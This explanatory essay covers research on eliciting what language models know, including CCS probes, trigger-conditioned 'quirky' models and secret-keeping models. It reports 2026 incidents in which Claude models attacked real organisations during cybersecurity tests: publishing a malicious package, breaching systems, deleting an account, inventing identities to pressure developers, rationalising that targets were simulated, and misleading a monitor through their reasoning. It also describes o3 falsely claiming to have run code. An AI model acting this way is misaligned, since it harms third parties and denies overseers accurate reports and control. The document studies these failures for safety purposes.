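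Translation is easy when the predictor records what is at each point in space. Christiano and colleagues worry more about a predictor whose concepts differ from human ones in more than level of detail and have no short explanation. The direct translator would then be a long, intricate function that training might never find. Even if training did find it, people would struggle to recognise it, because they would have to understand the predictor's concepts to check its answers. Looking inside the network does not avoid the difficulty. The first linear probes failed to find even Othello-GPT's simple board of "mine" and "yours", and a probe flexible enough for harder translations might compute the feature researchers hope to find even if the network does not represent it.

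People could try to adopt the predictor's model themselves. In a speculative method called *imitative generalisation*, an algorithm searches for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best model might drop familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber", so people who used it could predict every frame of the video and still not know how to label the scene.

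It might not be clear what an honest answer would be. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* raises this problem but sets it aside by assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so its negative results hold even without an ontology mismatch. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should answer "yes". If someone has swapped it for an identical one, "yes" is plainly wrong, whatever the AI's theory of matter, since the new chair looks the same only because somebody chose it to match.

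The vault's owner likewise wants to know whether the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is there. The answer does not depend on difficult cases such as carbon-14, so the reporter's task is easier than the diamond maximiser's.

### Searching for truth without labels

Labels cause much of the trouble, so some researchers have tried to find what a model knows without using any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", give the model one copy that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and record the activations for each. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No",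 so that a probe cannot simply detect the final word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The resulting probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true, so the researchers assigned the labels in whichever way gave the higher accuracy.

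They tested six language models on ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the sets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models resisted this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the model still represented the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

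Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed that CCS finds knowledge. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS test perfectly. Let $h$ be such a feature, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero whichever feature $h$ is.

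They then showed that this happens in practice. They gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. When the prompt described only Alice's general outlook, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions that outlook affected.

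*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the weakness similarly. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

The test with Alice resembles the vault problem. A person's beliefs about the diamond are as consistent as the truth about it, so a search for consistent answers could just as well find the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that work without labels to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. Anyone interpreting the activation readings from Claude's 2026 cybersecurity tests also has to ask whether a reading shows what the model believed or only what its text was about.

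### Tampered measurements and models that err on cue

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides data sets that more closely resemble the vault's camera. Its models learn to predict measurements that stand in for some outcome, according to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark's researchers then train probes, or retrain the models, on examples where the measurements match the outcome, and test whether the probes or retrained models still track the outcome when the measurements do not. Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody trained these models to know the true outcome, so a probe may fail because the model does not know it.

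They therefore built models that should know the truth but say something else. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

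The main test copied the position of the vault's owner, who can check only easy cases. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. They measured success by the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a probe with score $A$, the share of the gap that it recovers is

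$$\frac{A - A_\text{floor}}{A_\text{ceiling} - A_\text{floor}}$$

A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers set the floor, with an average score of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between them, scoring about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder.

These probes mostly did not learn to predict what the model was about to say, especially in the middle layers, even though that was the same as the truth when Alice was in the prompt. This is evidence that something like a direct translator can emerge from training on easy cases alone. CCS did worse, recovering 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

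Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that requires no translation. They recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the responses to a new question departed from that pattern. This measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. A vault could use such an alarm without anyone knowing how the predictor represents diamonds. However, the alarm would indicate only that the predictor was working unusually. An honest but unfamiliar scene could also set it off, so the researchers expect it to be difficult to choose a threshold.

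The task was probably easier with the models in these experiments than it would be in the vault. The models had already learned from ordinary human text, and most of the fine-tuning changed them only slightly, so they likely still encoded the correct answer when they gave the wrong one. The facts being tested could also be stated in human terms, such as whether a sum was right.

### Models that keep secrets

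More recent experiments have used models trained to withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it.

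The researchers recovered the word using methods that need only the model's outputs and others that examine its activations. One of the activation methods, the *logit lens*, applies the network's final step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict from that layer. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Cywiński and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and want the methods tested on more complex models.

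*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this to three families of models. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes models of this kind that know a secret word or the user's gender and use it in their answers, but deny knowing it when asked directly. An auditor was more likely to uncover the secrets with the elicitation methods, again including some that needed no access to the model's activations.

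These results are encouraging for catching lies, but they involve a secret that has a name in ordinary language, and in the Taboo game the investigator knows that the answer is a word. The vault's owner may not know what kind of trick to look for, and the predictor may represent the trick in a way that no list of words would capture.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the two reporters and proposes telling the model during training how good its oversight is, from poor to careful. In use, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If this works, the model will learn how answers improve with better oversight and continue the trend beyond anything it saw in training. ARC's earlier counterexample applies here too. The model might continue the trend only as far as a perfectly careful person with ordinary human concepts, who would still miss a trick with transistors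 that no person understands.

### Whether translation comes easily by default

The simplest training method may already work, which Christiano and colleagues find plausible at first sight. The predictor has to work out what is happening in the vault in order to predict the video, so the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. A human simulator has to do more, because it must predict the video and then work out how a person would reason about it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the predictor will also have concepts much like ours, so little translation will be needed.

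An optimist can also argue that the counterexamples to honest reporters, though valid, may matter little in practice, as happened with the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Those theorems look even more damaging, because they prove that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Engineers rarely worry about them, since the real world is much more orderly than a random problem and networks generalise well in practice.

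Thousands of successful systems show that networks can generalise despite the no-free-lunch theorems, whereas very few experiments show that a network's answers stay honest when people can't check them. Mallen and colleagues' probes are among the best evidence, and within their limits they support the optimists. But Mallen and colleagues also explain why such evidence is hard to get. If human experts couldn't answer the questions, the researchers would have nothing to score the probes against, so they have to use questions that people can answer and hide some of the answers from the method. Almost by definition, these questions fit human concepts.

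Researchers could make the tests harder by training models on data that contains few human categories, then looking for facts that they know but that aren't explicit in the data. Othello-GPT was a small example.

Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance of a solution that works even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Four and a half years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still described the problem as open and offered no solution.

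## Claude's cybersecurity tests of 2026: the real internet taken for a simulation

In four incidents in 2026, Claude attacked real organisations' computer systems during tests that Anthropic, Claude's developer, thought were sealed off from the internet. Two of the four models involved had written that the internet around them was simulated. Anthropic at first assumed they believed this, and later tested whether they did. Christiano and colleagues' imaginary vault raises a similar question.

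### Four incidents in unsealed test environments

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which Claude received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from another machine. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Each prompt stated that Claude had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible, and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this.

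The test was meant to run on a sealed network, but the network was connected to the real internet. The prompt described it as sealed, so Claude started with a false statement from the people who ran the test, who believed it too.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in September. The model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, and the model then accessed one company's database. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, broke into an outside system after the test environment shut down its assigned target. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the test. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

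In the remaining incident, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then broke into someone else's machine.

Anthropic studied the other three models in more depth, and they dealt with the question of reality differently.

| | What it said about its targets | Whether it checked | How the run ended |
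|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Raised the question briefly, then dismissed it | Time ran out as it prepared another package |
| Internal research model | Simulated, and later real | Ran tests, but drew the wrong conclusion | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Hardly considered whether it had permission | The target stopped responding |

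Mythos 5 and the research model incorrectly described the environment that had been built. Opus 4.7 correctly described the company as real but misjudged what the designers had intended.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic began its search in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents within two days. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

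Anthropic wrote that the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. The models had been told in their prompt that there was no internet access, and cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the claim, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

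On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It now identified two faults in the models: *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions) and *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could cause harm).

Anthropic still thought that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies of Claude and no attempt to hide evidence. A misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it kept attacking them after signs that they were real.

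In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. Anthropic later tested this by *resampling*, which means re-running a model from a chosen point in a record, often with the evidence edited. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the moment the model recognised the real company, only 5.5% of the new runs backed off within ten actions.

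The original run may therefore have been lucky. If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, independent of the others, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its decisions were closely linked, a run that had not stopped early might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

### Evidence that looked real out of context

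Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it acts or answers, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for websites' identities, and partly because the date was in 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine, but a model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so a correct date can look like one in the future. When security scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

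Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run separately and asking whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

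The difference between 79% and 1% reflects more than bias. The fresh copies saw each output without the rest of the record, which included the statement that there was no internet access, and Anthropic asked them directly whether the output was real. The result would also be easier to interpret if we knew what share of outputs from a properly sealed test such copies call real.

### How far the evidence should have moved the model

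The prompt gave Mythos 5 a good reason to start out confident that everything was simulated. Suppose its initial odds were 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Let $R$ mean that the world is real and $S$ that it is simulated. By Bayes' rule, independent cues $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(R\mid c_1,c_2,c_3)}{P(S\mid c_1,c_2,c_3)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(c_1\mid R)}{P(c_1\mid S)}\times\frac{P(c_2\mid R)}{P(c_2\mid S)}\times\frac{P(c_3\mid R)}{P(c_3\mid S)}$$

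If each cue is 20 times likelier in a real world than in a simulated one, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{99}\times 20^3 \approx 81$$

Even a model that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation should change its mind quickly, because the probability that the world is real rises from 1% to 17% after one cue, 80% after two and 99% after three.

If the model decides that a good simulation would contain each cue too, every ratio becomes 1, and the probability stays at 1% however many cues it finds. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when it found many real web domains and called them "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

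A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same cues as the real one, but the model should estimate how likely such a replica is before seeing the cues, rather than raise the estimate afterwards to fit them. Suppose the initial 99% for simulation consists of 98.9% for an ordinary simulation and 0.1% for a perfect replica. The three cues make the ordinary simulation very unlikely but do not change the odds between the replica and the real internet, so the probability of the real internet rises from 1% to about 90%. To remain 99% sure of a simulation, the model would have had to assign nearly all of the initial 99% to a perfect replica.

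Real cues are rarely independent. Three strange security certificates might all come from one device that intercepts traffic, and if so, they should count as little more than one cue. A careful model in Mythos 5's position might therefore have stayed uncertain for some time.

Uncertainty would not have justified the attack, however. Let $p$ be the probability that a target is real, $B$ the benefit of solving the exercise if it is simulated, and $H$ the harm if it is real. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

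$$(1-p)\,B > p\,H$$

At $p = 0.05$, the harm would have to be less than 19 times the benefit for the attack to be worthwhile. It is hard to see how solving an exercise could be worth more than a nineteenth of the harm of attacking a stranger's systems. Recklessness is therefore a problem even if the model sincerely believed it was probably in a simulation.

### What changed the model's words and what changed its actions

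Anthropic paused the record of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility up to about 88% of the time. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250, out of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that it was on the real internet had accumulated.

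The rate jumped back to about 40% after the second *compaction*, a step that condenses a long record so the model can continue. The model's answers may therefore have depended on how much of its earlier reasoning was still in its context.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when answering ordinary follow-up questions, but 27% when Anthropic told it the answer would be a private note that no operator would read. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action than after other actions (13% against 17%). Anthropic does not consider either effect large.

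When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it reversed itself and claimed that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5%, then called this figure a lazy hedge and reduced it to 2% or less without any new evidence. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of a belief. They might also come from a model that has no settled belief.

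Anthropic used resampling experiments to test whether the stated belief controlled the model's actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package, Anthropic added signs that the model's surroundings were real. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Adding signs of a simulation did not change that share much either.

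When Anthropic added an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, none of the re-runs published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results fit a model that knew it was on the real internet and used the simulation as an excuse, but also one that was unsure and treated the lack of proof as permission to continue. The unambiguous line favours the second explanation, because a model that already knew where it was should have learned nothing from being told. However, a direct statement might also have made the excuse impossible to maintain. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

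The model's recent actions also affected whether it stopped. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's recent actions contributed to its biased reasoning, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

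The chain of thought also misled another AI, a monitor based on Opus 4.8 that looks for dangerous behaviour in records of Claude's work. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 run, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

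### Weak evidence from the activations

Anthropic also looked for signs of belief in the model's activations. It used *natural language autoencoders*, which turn activations into a paragraph describing them, and a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found before a given word.

Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in the text accompanying 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. For example, when the model filled in a payment form that it called simulated, the description mentioned a real checkout page. The template lens detected traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

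In another analysis, 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (about 4%) produced a stable signal of rationalisation. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". That description may only be a summary of the text, because in these answers the model was arguing that its world was simulated.

A similar doubt applies to the signals that something was real. The fresh copies had shown that Mythos 5 could recognise realistic outputs, so its activations might have reflected that a page looked real without the model concluding that it was. Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem when their probes detected a fictional character's opinion instead of the model's own knowledge. Autoencoder descriptions can also be made up. Anthropic calls the activation results inconclusive on their own and puts more trust in the chain of thought and follow-up answers, mainly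 because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

### When the internet was open on purpose

The same behaviour occurred in a separate incident without a false statement about internet access. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

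In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the developers to accept it. The developers did not accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the developers as part of the scenario. This position was closer to Opus 4.7's than to Mythos 5's own claim, in the PyPI run, that the whole internet was simulated.

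*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that soon after the incident, AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real. The institute published further findings in October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reported that Mythos 5 continued its attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people unconnected with the test, and that it often acknowledged the attacks could cause harm. Anthropic's replays from one point in the record led to the attack 83% of the time with Mythos 5, but at most 13% of the time with three other models.

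This is hard to reconcile with the September experiment, in which one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. The wording may have mattered, or the warnings may have stopped working after a few turns, as the reminders about scope did. Either way, AISI's findings weaken the case that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known the truth.

### The research model's tests and Opus 4.7's assumption

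The internal research model tried much harder to find out where it was. After its target disappeared, it ran experiments and wrote about 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on whether the internet was real. Security certificates were genuine, but some replies seemed to arrive too fast to have crossed a real network. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

The model classed 31% of this evidence as real, while a separate copy that saw each piece on its own classed 66% as real. In 75% of replays, the model again concluded that the real internet was a simulation. When Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never tried to attack the systems it had found, but it always began to search for other targets that might be simulated.

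The model's persistence in trying to complete the task seems to have been part of the problem. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to leave an impossible task before attacking anyone.

Unlike with Mythos 5, stated belief strongly affected the research model's behaviour. The model backed off in every re-run when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated. It was also more open about its bias, always conceding at least part of the charge in follow-up questions, but its promises were less reliable. In 225 of 300 answers, it said that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be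 real, and in 210 of those it then carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

Opus 4.7 said that its target was real in 89% of its answers, and in 75% it also said that it had authorisation. On average, it estimated a 47% probability that the target was a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, and a 25% probability that the company it was attacking was real and had no connection to the exercise.

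Anthropic's edits confirmed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it was authorised to act than on whether the target was real. With a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the model acted against the target 67% of the time, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. A firm prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero.

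The model brought up permission unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs. But when Anthropic asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. It already had the information to answer correctly, so its earlier "yes" was a poor indication of what it could have worked out.

### Why training might favour "simulated"

Anthropic suggests that Claude's training may have biased it towards this conclusion. Many of its training environments are simulations or have no effect on the real world, so a model may learn to assume that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

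This would be another case of underdetermination. If every website in training is fake, a model that checks whether a website is fake before acting carelessly can earn the same reward as one that assumes it is, and the two would behave differently only on a real website.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one case, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It was right, but this habit is dangerous in a model that cannot reliably tell whether it is in a sandbox.

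In the computer-use tasks where this habit was concentrated, its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning also became less common, so the evidence does not show that reward strengthened the habit. A general assumption that the world is simulated could still have formed without these excuses becoming more common, but Anthropic found no definite root cause.

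Anthropic found that one of its decisions had probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them using early forms of environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, an AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Training with more of these environments lowered a checkpoint's average score from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

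### Tests that a model recognises as tests

In the incidents, models mistook the real world for a test. The opposite can also happen, when developers want a test to pass for real use but the model recognises that it is a test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. A model that has it could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Charles Ofria's digital organisms did this when they stopped replicating in response to the test's fixed inputs.

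This matters most for tests of whether a model will misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that an alignment test has to show what a model will do when it has the opportunity, rather than what it can do, as in a capability test. Measuring this is much harder if the model can tell that the opportunity is artificial.

A model can output "this is a test" during a test without having recognised that it is in one. Let $h$ be how often it does so in tests and $f$ how often in real use. Its ability to tell tests from real use depends on the difference, $h - f$. A model that always assumes it is in a simulation has an $h$ and $f$ of 100%, so it is right in every test but has no evaluation awareness. Mythos 5's behaviour in the PyPI run suggests a high $f$, and measuring only $h$ would make this tendency look like an ability to recognise tests.

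In 2026, Anthropic asked several models, just before the harmful step in each incident record, whether the systems involved were real, which they were. The newer Mythos 5.1 answered yes about 65% of the time on the records from Mythos 5 and about 79% on those from the internal research model. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 answered yes between 0% and 22% of the time. Mythos 5.1 was better at recognising real systems, at least when reading about another model's actions.

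Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incidents, in which an AI auditor plays the part of the outside world and the task can only be solved by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 caused severe harm, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better, at 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had even lower rates of 21% and 22%.

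The rates are hard to interpret because the models were right to think that the environment was simulated. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm, it had said that its environment was a simulation. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated everything as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. If a model causes harm only after deciding that its world is fake, then

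$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decides it is fake})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{decides it is fake})$$

A harm rate of about 31% could come from a model that recognizes the simulation 90% of the time and causes harm in a third of those cases, or from one that recognizes it 40% of the time and causes harm in more than three-quarters of those cases. The difference would matter on the real internet, which would lack the clues that revealed the simulation, such as messages from supposed people that read like AI writing. Anthropic reports that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to cause severe harm when they did. But it can't tell how often they would reach that conclusion about a real system.

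The auditor also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. High rates may also partly reflect a model's correct belief that nobody could be hurt. In other tests, evaluation awareness could lower the rates if a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, so a low rate is reassuring only if the model believed the situation was real.

Replaying the actual incidents avoids some of these difficulties, since the evidence in those records came from the real internet. Anthropic had newer models generate a single turn from the points just before the harmful actions. Opus 5 always declined to proceed in the Mythos 5 record but almost never declined in the research model's record. Mythos 5.1 declined about 75% to 85% of the time in all three records. But these models were continuing another model's work, so the results don't show what they would have done from the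 beginning.

Other simulated tests ranked the models differently. In tasks that a model could finish only by crossing its sandbox's boundary, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. None of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards did so in 38% of runs.

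Anthropic had not seen any of this in its testing before release, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such tests. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of a later model's safety report, includes a section on models' willingness to publish harmful material in public software registries.

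### Who has checked Anthropic's account

Most of these findings come from Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify what the models wrote and could not check all their decisions by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single grader. By that standard, the finding that extra signs of reality changed Mythos 5's words but not its actions is stronger than the exact figure of 56% for retreats under questioning.

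The company has an interest in how its models appear, although its second report was much less favourable to them than its first. It published the record of the PyPI incident for others to examine, but outsiders cannot repeat every experiment from that record, because resampling requires access to the model and reading activations requires access to its internals.

Early outside criticism was mostly about containment and legal responsibility. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* that it was surprising that AI companies still lacked a secure enough sandbox for models this capable. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, warned in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that victims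 could file criminal complaints. He also said that AI companies using such incidents for marketing were "playing with fire". Neither criticism was about whether Anthropic was right about what its models believed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has argued that independent researchers should lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish what motives drove the models' behaviour and how training produced those motives. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

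Anthropic has engaged METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to records and staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported in September that the agreement would initially run for eight weeks and that the two sides could extend it. Eight weeks from the announcement would be early November. As of late October, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

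Two other METR publications address different questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

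## Asking models what they did and how they did it

Mythos 5's answers about whether its world was real are hard to judge, because there is no independent record of what it believed. Other self-reports are easier to check. Researchers can look in a log to see whether a model ran a program, and they can sometimes trace how it reached an answer. Two such checks in 2025 found detailed, plausible reports that were false.

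### Code that o3 never ran

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shortly before its release in April 2025. This version had no tools, so it could only write text. People and automated investigators held more than a thousand conversations with it, and the researchers searched the transcripts for odd behaviour.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a large random prime number. The model gave one and claimed to have tested it with a Python program, but the number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 replied that it had generated a real prime but copied it wrongly, and that it had lost the original by closing the program. In other conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

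The researchers could check these claims without examining o3's activations, because this version could not run code. The same claim from the released version could be true, since OpenAI's system card lists Python among that version's tools. To check it, the researchers would need a record of the model's tool use.

Transluce suggested several explanations. Training that rewards only correct final answers does little to encourage a model to say that it cannot do something. The model also lost its chain of thought after each reply, so it could no longer consult its reasoning when a user asked how it had found a number. It would have been accurate to say that it did not know, but people rarely write that they can't remember what they did a minute ago.

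Another possibility is that o3 was continuing a familiar kind of conversation and filling in the missing details, rather than concealing a fact that it had represented. A human programmer asked for a prime might well run a script on a laptop and then close the window, so such a person could have made o3's claims in good faith. Inventing a laptop also had no obvious benefit for o3.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

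Checking a model's account of its own reasoning requires looking inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features led to a given answer, then suppressed or swapped features in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

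When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

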